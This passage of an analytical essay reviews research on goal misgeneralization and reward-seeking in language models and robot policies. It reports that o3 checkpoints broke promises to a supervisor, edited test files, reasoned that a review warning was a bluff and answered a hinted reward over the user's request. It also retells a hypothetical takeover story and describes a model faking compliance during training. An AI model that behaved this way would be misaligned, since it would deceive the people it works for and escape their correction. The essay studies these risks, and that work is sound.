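Here f is one of the two styles. If the first copy uses single quotes in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that always used single quotes would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership's preference would have a negative gap.

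To average over different styles, the researchers convert each rate p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. Rises from 50 to 73 percent and from 95 to 98 percent then both count as about 1, so a style that is already common can still show an effect. In the example, the gap in log odds is about 1.7.

### Models whose aims were known

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

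The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training had moved the gap toward users in all four sets. The explanation is reasonable, but it means a single gap can point to the wrong party, so comparing the gap before and after training is safer.

They made that comparison on two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks in which a model could earn reward by editing the files that tested its code, and both learned to do so. They measured how often each model built lists with a list comprehension, a compact expression, instead of a loop. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that the training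 had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

The synthetic documents didn't mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing that wouldn't explain the increase. But the reward itself favored cheating, so this is a case of reward misspecification. A preference for the grader's verdict over the task is less surprising in these models than it would be after training with a correct reward.

### A production training run

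The main results come from four checkpoints (saved versions) of a model from one reinforcement-learning run. The run was a part of OpenAI's o3 training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

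On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the first checkpoint to the last, no matter which party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of standard programming exercises. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

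The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards task completion above all else and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, a model needed a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

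| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often, near 87 percent of the time, before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. Learning that the leadership demands honesty made little difference, but learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

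In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail unless the code was complete. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

### How firm the increase is

Later checkpoints might be better at recalling the documents, and they did mention the documents' contents more often. On ten of the task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share mentioning those contents rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew. But on each of those ten sets, at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers met that condition, so the check is weaker than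 it sounds. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, which also appears among answers of similar length.

Some documents might also have lost more believability than others. After much training on coding tasks, a model could find it plausible that a grader cares about quotation marks but not that a chief executive does. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one gave slightly lower scores for all four parties and showed no sign of special trust in documents about the grader. They regard this as weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how much it relies on a document. They have not yet tested whether the late checkpoint would side with the grader over an authority on code, such as Python's official style guide. Siding with the grader there would make it harder to argue that the checkpoint just associates coding style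 with graders more than with executives.

The results differed when the researchers used a simpler method, stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of instilling them through documents. Both o3 checkpoints still favored the grader, but the late one's preference was no stronger overall and was weaker in several conditions. The researchers suspect that capable models recognize such prompts as tests. With one version of the prompt, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, favored the grader by 40 points over users and 19 points over the leadership. When the prompt included a short line encouraging it to think about the purpose of the task, it instead favored users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

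That instability is a good reason to distrust the prompt version. However, the researchers also argue against it partly because it didn't show the increase they expected, and that argument can't then be used as evidence for the increase. Both versions had correctly identified the aims of models with a known preference. The document version is probably the better measure, because nothing in its test prompts reveals the conflict. In a scan of about 80,000 responses, the researchers found only one in which a model considered that what it had learned from the documents might be fake, though models could have had doubts they didn't write down.

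The evidence for the increase comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers needed many attempts to find a reliable way to train the model on the documents, so if another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether that model was not reward-seeking or had not absorbed the documents.

Whether the o3 result is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the reward in that run was correct. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that observed successful cheating stayed very rare across the training environments over this period. This suggests that, unlike Redwood's models, o3 did not learn to follow the grader mainly by being rewarded for cheating. Goal misgeneralization is therefore the more likely description, but it isn't certain, because observers can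 miss cheating and a grader that checks only the finished code doesn't reward honesty along the way.

### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the model's written reasoning from the same run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's story. For instance, a model playing an airline's compliance assistant might start reasoning about how its report would be scored in a dataset.

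Metagaming increased during training in tests of engineering ability and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training run included no alignment environments. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

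One comparison suggests that this was more than a verbal habit. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, so it had something to gain by deliberately doing badly. During training, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. There was no such increase when they told it instead that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

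Even so, reasoning about a grader is weaker evidence of a learned aim than a change in behavior. A model can work out what its grader will reward and then do something else. In one test, the model considered more and more things the grader might reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. Its reasoning often alternated between so many possibilities that the researchers could not tell which one had determined its action.

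Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of the capabilities run and the released version of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of responses, and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the log test learned to behave well for the right reasons or only stopped writing about the grader.

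### An odd number or an even one

A much simpler test sets an instruction against a hint about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the Apollo and OpenAI study by its authors, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint answered 4.

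*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* explores many variations of this conflict. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It stopped following the hint when the researchers renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the field meant, rather than just assuming that such an odd detail in a prompt was there to be used. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding the hint entirely in its written reasoning.

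The model still followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned. It also still disobeyed the user in some responses, though not all, after being warned that a person would read its reasoning if it did. In some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff because nobody could review so much data.

The hint describes a flawed reward, since it rewards disobeying the user. But nobody trained the model on this test, so the flaw can't have caused the behavior. Like the moved coin, the hint shows what the model had already learned to follow. Whether that counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the reward in the earlier training run.

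### Four games with loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies models during training rather than after it. The researchers built four training environments with deliberate loopholes and watched whether language models learned to exploit them. Models often did, without any instruction to cheat, and their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved.

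IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four games and presents them as examples of a problem that can arise even when the reward is correct, but this is true of at most one of the games.

| Game | What the model learned to exploit | Was the reward correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Differences in writing style between test-like and everyday requests | Possibly |
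| Audited self-grading | Rare checks on its claims to have answered correctly | No, it paid for undetected false claims |
| Proxy metric gaming | A score for summaries based on overlapping words | No, it measured the wrong thing |
| Reward tampering | A score field that the model could edit | No, the model could set its own reward |

In the first game, models learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like an everyday message. If nearly all the harmful requests in training were in the test-like style, refusing requests in that style was a proxy for refusing harmful ones, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If training also rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests in the everyday style, the reward was flawed.

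The self-grading game is a case of reward misspecification because the training rewards lying. Suppose that a model earns 1 point for claiming to be correct, but loses 3 points instead if an auditor catches a false claim. If auditors check one answer in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points on average, while admitting a mistake earns nothing. With these numbers, lying scores higher on average unless auditors check at least a quarter of the answers.

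These games also don't show that the models were reward-seeking. According to IBM Research, models found the first two exploits by chance, earned reward and then repeated them. Reinforcement can produce such a habit in a model that has no representation of its grader, just as it taught the CoastRunners boat to circle in a lagoon. IBM Research compares the exploits to general skills that carry over to new tasks, but the study describes the transfer more cautiously, as "structured but limited". Testing these models with the method of opposite beliefs could show whether any had learned to follow graders in general.

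### An end or a means

A model might seek its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do what they expect the grader to reward. They would differ once the grader lost its power over them, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep earning it.

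In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who had studied the model wrote that the correct interpretation of the late checkpoint's reasoning is "we can't tell what it is". The researcher was disagreeing with people who had concluded from this reasoning that the model just wanted reward in the task at hand, and who found that reassuring. Asking the model what it wants doesn't help, since almost any question about reward makes it reason at length about what the questioner wants to hear.

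Another participant argued that the number test does provide evidence. A model with a hidden long-term aim should avoid such obvious bait, because taking it reveals misbehavior that developers might train away. The researcher replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to follow the hint. A model with a long-term aim would also risk little by taking the reward, because developers rarely respond to such minor misbehavior with heavy retraining. It might even have come to seek reward out of habit, without thinking about its long-term aim each time.

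This reply shows that the number test can't rule out a hidden aim, but the reply isn't evidence that the model had one. The researcher doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal in secret, because it couldn't carry out long tasks. The simpler explanation is that training on graded tasks taught the model to look for what earns a good grade, at least in similar settings.

Researchers could also use synthetic documents to make a model believe that a particular grader's scores no longer affect how the model is trained or used, then see whether it still follows that grader's preferences. If it stopped, it had probably been seeking approval as a means to something else. If it continued, it might value approval for its own sake, or it might only be following a habit that had always been rewarded.

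## How well the toy cases represent frontier systems

The argument that goal misgeneralization threatens frontier systems, the most capable models that AI companies train, has five premises:

1. Training leaves a system's goal underspecified.
2. Some proxy goal fits the training about as well as the intended goal does.
3. Training may select the proxy.
4. The system's skills survive the shift to new situations.
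5. The system then pursues the proxy coherently, choosing whatever actions serve it.

If all five premises hold, a system could do serious harm even though its developers rewarded it correctly. The games support the first four, although researchers built the ambiguity and the proxy into most of these games. They only partly support the fifth, coherent pursuit. The cheese agent reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, but contextual heuristics could explain much of what such agents do. A premise that holds in a game might also fail for a model that was trained on much of the internet and takes instructions in words.

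### Which proxies survive varied training

A frontier model trains on far more varied tasks than the coin agent did, and each new kind of task can rule out some proxies. A rule as narrow as "go right" would earn no reward for writing code, translating letters or answering medical questions. Instructions also help, because a user can tell a language model which of two possible goals to pursue, whereas the coin agent had only its reward to learn from.

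But varied training tasks remove a proxy only if at least one of them contradicts it. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them. That proxy would affect behavior in many more situations than running right would. Shah and colleagues add that some features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war. Developers can't vary all of these features, or even list them all.

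The toy games add little to the case for underspecification in frontier models, because there is better evidence. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in ordinary models without deliberately making the task ambiguous. OpenAI's o3 checkpoints increasingly did what they predicted their grader would reward, a proxy that fits almost any task.

### What training selects in a pretrained model

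The coin agent had no earlier training to draw on. A pretrained language model can already imitate many kinds of people, so reinforcement learning may mostly change which of its existing behaviors it uses. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an artificial example of this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on an equal mix of two behaviors. As Alice, the model introduced itself by name, answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B. As Bob, it introduced itself by that name and did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels.

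The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A and fell from 40 percent to zero under label B, though it could still have answered the same questions. Training had selected a behavior that did well in training and badly elsewhere. But the researchers had planted both behaviors, and neither answered questions under both labels, so the experiment doesn't show that training would select a narrow behavior over a better one that earned the same reward.

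Their mathematical model does cover ties of that kind. Suppose a model uses behavior i with probability wᵢ, which depends on an adjustable score for that behavior. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, each score changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the average reward for behavior i and R is the average over everything the model does. When two behaviors earn the same high reward, the one the model already uses more has the larger wᵢ, so its score rises faster. Suppose a model starts by pursuing the intended goal 60 percent of the time and a proxy 20 percent, and does something useless the other 20 percent. By the time the useless behavior has fallen to 2 percent, the intended goal is at about 87 percent and the proxy at 11. If the proxy had started at 60 percent, it would have won by the same margin.

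Real training also changes the behaviors themselves, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that pretraining can decide between equally rewarded behaviors before any reward arrives. That is encouraging if pretrained models already lean toward doing what people ask. Ngo and colleagues cite as a hopeful sign that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and could then follow them in French. It had apparently learned something more general than a response to English commands.

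Ngo and colleagues warn against assuming that a model will adopt its developers' goals just because it understands them. Training selects for low error and for whatever the method's inductive biases favor, and a model can use its understanding of people to pursue something else. An accurate idea of what the user wants helps a model earn reward in most tasks, so training should tend to connect that idea to the model's actions. The same reasoning applies to an accurate idea of what the grader wants, which helps at least as often.

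### Robots that return to the usual place

Large robot policies are a useful intermediate case. A vision-language-action model starts as a pretrained model of images and text, then learns to control a robot arm from recorded demonstrations. It has much of the background knowledge that the coin agent lacked, and it takes instructions in words. It learns from correct demonstrations instead of a reward, but these can be just as ambiguous about the intended goal.

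Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The objects in the tests are in almost the same positions as in training. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models with success rates above 90 percent nearly always failed when the researchers moved the objects. When they removed the salad dressing, a robot grasped at the empty space where the bottle had been. The robot still picked up the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

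In *LIBERO-PRO* the robots mostly failed at everything once objects moved. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead left familiar scenes unchanged and asked for a different task. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4 percent of the time and the old training task 78.6 percent of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model completed the new task 13.2 percent of the time and the old one 60.9 percent. In one set of scenes, removing the old task's object doubled average success on the new task, from 20 to 40 percent.

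A robot that carries out a task it was trained on might be responding to the scene, or it might associate each object's name with a place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Of six models, three reached for the same place as in the scene's original task. The other three, all from Physical Intelligence, usually reached for the place where the requested object had been in its own training scenes. Both rules fitted the training demonstrations, and different models learned different ones.

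Zhang and colleagues also examined π0.5's internal processing. When they moved an object, the part of the network that processed the object's name attended to (drew information from) its new position in the image, but the arm usually went to the old position. Information from the instruction could reach the arm's controls directly or through the network's processing of the image. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached the moved object, excluding cases where a habit could have taken it there.

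| Change to the network | Reached the moved object, out of 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes when the object was in its usual place. So the model had two ways of finding its target, which agreed in training but conflicted afterward, and it usually followed the wrong one. This weakens the hope that a model will act on the correct goal once it represents that goal. However, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0 to 52.6 percent on a standard set of tests.

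The robot experiments give weaker support to the premises about skill and coherent pursuit. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a small model, SmolVLA, to pick up one of five objects, each of which appeared in only three of a table's five regions during training. When an object appeared in one of its other two regions, the success rate fell from 44 percent to zero. The robot still grasped some object in 31 percent of episodes, down from 57 percent, so it had kept only part of its skill.

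A robot that closes its gripper on empty air is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, since "repeat the usual motion" describes its behavior. The coin agent at least jumped over obstacles it had never seen. In Fang and colleagues' scenes, everything needed for the old task was still in its usual place, so a robot that completed the task from start to finish may also have been repeating its usual motions, though this looks more purposeful. Researchers could test whether a robot was pursuing the old task by putting an obstacle in its way and seeing whether it found another route.

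### More data, or more of the right data

The robots' training data help to explain their failures. Developers often combine many smaller datasets, each recorded in a different laboratory with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, calculated how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, would then predict the task. For two equally large datasets with no angles or tasks in common, the strength of the association is

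4 / (C + 4)

on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). C measures variety. It is the sum of four entropies, in bits, one for the angles and one for the tasks in each dataset. If each laboratory recorded one task from one angle, C is 0 and the association is perfect. If each recorded 16 equally common tasks from 16 equally common angles, every entropy is 4 bits, so C is 16 and the association falls to 0.2. Adding more recordings of the same tasks from the same angles would not change it at all.

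Xing and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on one task seen from one angle and a second task seen from another. When they asked for the second task from the first angle, the robot did the first task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. Emukpere and colleagues' results suggest that even this may not be enough. They removed the shortcut by placing objects at random across the table and trained SmolVLA on 100,000 demonstrations, but it picked up the right object only 2 percent of the time.

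*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a Physical Intelligence model from April 2026 that did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on two tasks where the instructions contradicted its training data. The model learned from several kinds of robots, videos of people, and failed attempts labeled as failures. Its training prompts included details of how to do each task and sometimes a picture of the desired result. In one test, the researchers told it to put trash in the tub and dishes in the bin, after training it to do the reverse. In the other, they told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all their recordings of that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. On the microwave task, the model depended on pictures of the intermediate steps, which a separate model generated.

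This is good evidence that broad training can overcome a strong bias in the data. It doesn't directly answer the LIBERO results, because developers had fine-tuned those models on a narrow set of demonstrations, while π0.7 was tested without such fine-tuning. The model's ability to combine skills also has limits. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

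### Good behavior that spreads

Broad training might also help because a language model may generalize through a character, or persona, as the insecure-code experiments suggested. If so, an honest character could make it behave honestly in situations no one anticipated. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether good traits spread the way bad ones had.

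Researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had designed for other purposes, covering areas such as deception, cheating and medical advice. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 and declined significantly on three.

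In a stricter test, all the special conversations were about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best. When the researchers instead rewarded general helpfulness in the multi-domain conversations, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, so the reward mattered, not just the subject matter.

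The new model also refused more requests on the alignment evaluations, 23.9 percent against 13.2 percent, so some of the gain could have come from caution. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have learned to recognize tests. As evidence against this, it did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used real user conversations, though by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 over all 53 evaluations.

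These results are the best evidence that frontier models generalize more helpfully than the coin agent did. If the models had learned only a rule about medical conversations, their cheating in code would not have decreased. But the evidence for a single underlying character is modest, since scores on different alignment evaluations correlated at only about 0.11 on average across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The training also rewarded good behavior directly in hard cases, which is closer to moving the coin during training than to leaving it at the end of every level.

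Another attempt to shape a model's character had much less effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

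On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three models differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the models that had read about good and bad AI systems usually behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, OpenAI found no significant difference in the models' average scores. The researchers tried only one collection of documents and one model size, so other documents or sizes might work better. But if reading about well-behaved AI systems gave a model a lasting character, some of the difference should have remained in the agent tasks. Rewarding a model for good behavior seems to affect what it does in a wider range of situations than describing good behavior to it.

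### Better planning toward the wrong goal

An agent that pursues a proxy coherently should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether language models do. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays consistent, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance divided by total error "incoherence". The coin agent would score close to 0, because it runs to the right-hand end almost every time.

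Models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

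Their results count against treating every failure as evidence of a hidden aim. But most of the tasks were exam questions and software repairs, where a model with a wrong goal would usually still aim for the right answer. A model that sought its grader's approval would make scattered mistakes on hard physics questions, as any other model would. Its wrong goal would show only when the grader's approval didn't match correctness, and the tasks weren't designed to create such cases.

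If a system does have a coherent wrong goal, making it more capable can make matters worse. For example, Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans with two learned models, one of the world (the transition model) and one of reward. It simulates many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose the tomato robot works this way, and its reward model wrongly gives a high value to low green fruit. With a poor transition model, it misjudges the movement of its gripper and picks only 40 of the 100 green tomatoes it reaches for, losing 40 points under the true reward. With a better transition model, it predicts the gripper's movement more accurately, so it picks 95 green tomatoes and loses 95 points.

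Better planning also lets a policy evaluate more options, including unusual ones that its reward model scores incorrectly. Ngo and colleagues imagine a policy that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search will probably find profitable schemes that fit its concept but not ours.

The argument assumes that the reward model's errors are systematic and persist as planning improves. This is reasonable for the tomato robot, whose two models learn separate things. It is less certain for a language model, because the training that improves its knowledge of the world also improves its knowledge of what people want. A direct test would improve only an agent's planning, keep its wrong goal fixed, and measure how much more true reward it lost.

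### The "merge button" and other hypothetical cases

Shah and colleagues use hypothetical stories to extend the argument to powerful systems. In one, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that take effect when a person clicks "merge". The company trains the system on programmers' preferences between pairs of these proposals. The system writes excellent code, so the company gives it broader and more creative work.

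In the story, however, the system's actual goal is to get people to click the merge button. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. As the system reads more of the internet, it learns that it is a neural network and that its developers would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. Once it is confident that nobody will notice, it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself and steals billions of dollars. It uses the money to bribe people to click "merge" on proposals whose contents no longer matter, and it ruins anyone who tries to stop it.

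Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" and don't expect events to unfold as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The toy cases make the story's opening believable, because useful code and merged code coincide in training, just as the coin and the end of the level do. They don't support the next step, in which the system's goal is to get clicks in any form and over any length of time. The system could equally have learned the goal of writing the kind of code that reviewers approve, and a bribe would not serve that goal.

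In a milder story, an AI assistant arranges a user's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic the user always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learns to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever the user prefers. When the user asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant argues for a restaurant and gives false assurances about vaccination. The story doesn't require the assistant to plan a takeover, and its first mistake closely resembles the ones in the games. The lying goes further, because the assistant would have to understand the user's wishes and work against them.

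### When the system knows it is in training

In the games, researchers could correct a proxy goal by including enough levels in which pursuing it lost reward. This may fail with a system that knows it is in training. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans toward a different goal from the one its developers reward. If it considers only the next step, it takes the action its own goal favors, receives less reward, and is changed by training. If it plans far ahead, it may work out that low reward would lead to its goal being changed, and so take the rewarded action for as long as training lasts. Training then does little to change its goal, because the policy behaves as rewarded even on levels meant to distinguish the two goals.

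This possibility has no counterpart in the coin game, and it could make frontier systems harder to correct than the toy agents. The evidence for it is incomplete. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well during training and badly after a certain date, and found that safety training often failed to remove the bad behavior. The experiment shows that such behavior can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

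Retraining a system regularly on recent tasks might not help either. Barzdukas and colleagues built a version of their model that distinguished tasks by year. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks corrected the underperformance for that year but not for 2027. Again, the researchers built in this pattern to show that it was possible.

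Proxy goals are harder to catch in longer tasks. A coin agent's episode is short, and anyone can see where the agent finished. A system that manages a project for months has more opportunities to act on a proxy before anyone checks the result, and it can also change its own circumstances, as the tree-chopping agent did.

Reward is also less reliable outside games. People who grade a long report or a large program can make mistakes, especially in the unfamiliar cases that would separate the intended goal from a proxy. Ngo and colleagues describe an early example in which people rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a simulated claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. More training on misjudged cases could then strengthen the proxy, as with the tomato robot's faulty color sensor.

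### What would count against the analogy

The analogy would look much weaker if systems with broad pretraining usually resolved an ambiguous goal in the intended way. Researchers could test this by repeating the coin experiment on such systems, for example by fine-tuning π0.7 on demonstrations in which each object always lies in one place, then moving the objects. If π0.7 still reached them about as often, over many training runs and many kinds of change, its pretraining would have led it to the intended goal even though the demonstrations left that goal ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 in the same way and found that π0.5 reached moved objects in about a fifth of episodes, while π0 almost never did.

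Researchers could train a language model on coding tasks in which fixing the fault and satisfying the reviewer always require the same work, then test it on tasks where a superficial repair would satisfy the reviewer but leave the fault in place. The tests would have to look like ordinary use, so that the model had no reason to behave differently. If models consistently fixed the fault, and more capable models did so more often, that would be strong evidence against the premise that training may select the proxy. If models sometimes left the fault in place, but gave up or behaved erratically whenever the easy route to approval was blocked, that would instead cast doubt on the premise that they pursue the proxy coherently.

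A high score on tasks like those in training would not show that a system had learned the intended goal, because the coin agent scored well on such tasks too. Jagadeesh and colleagues' evaluations on real user conversations are closer to the test needed, but their training rewarded the intended behavior in cases where it was hard to get right. The missing test would use a system whose training rewarded the intended goal and a proxy exactly equally.
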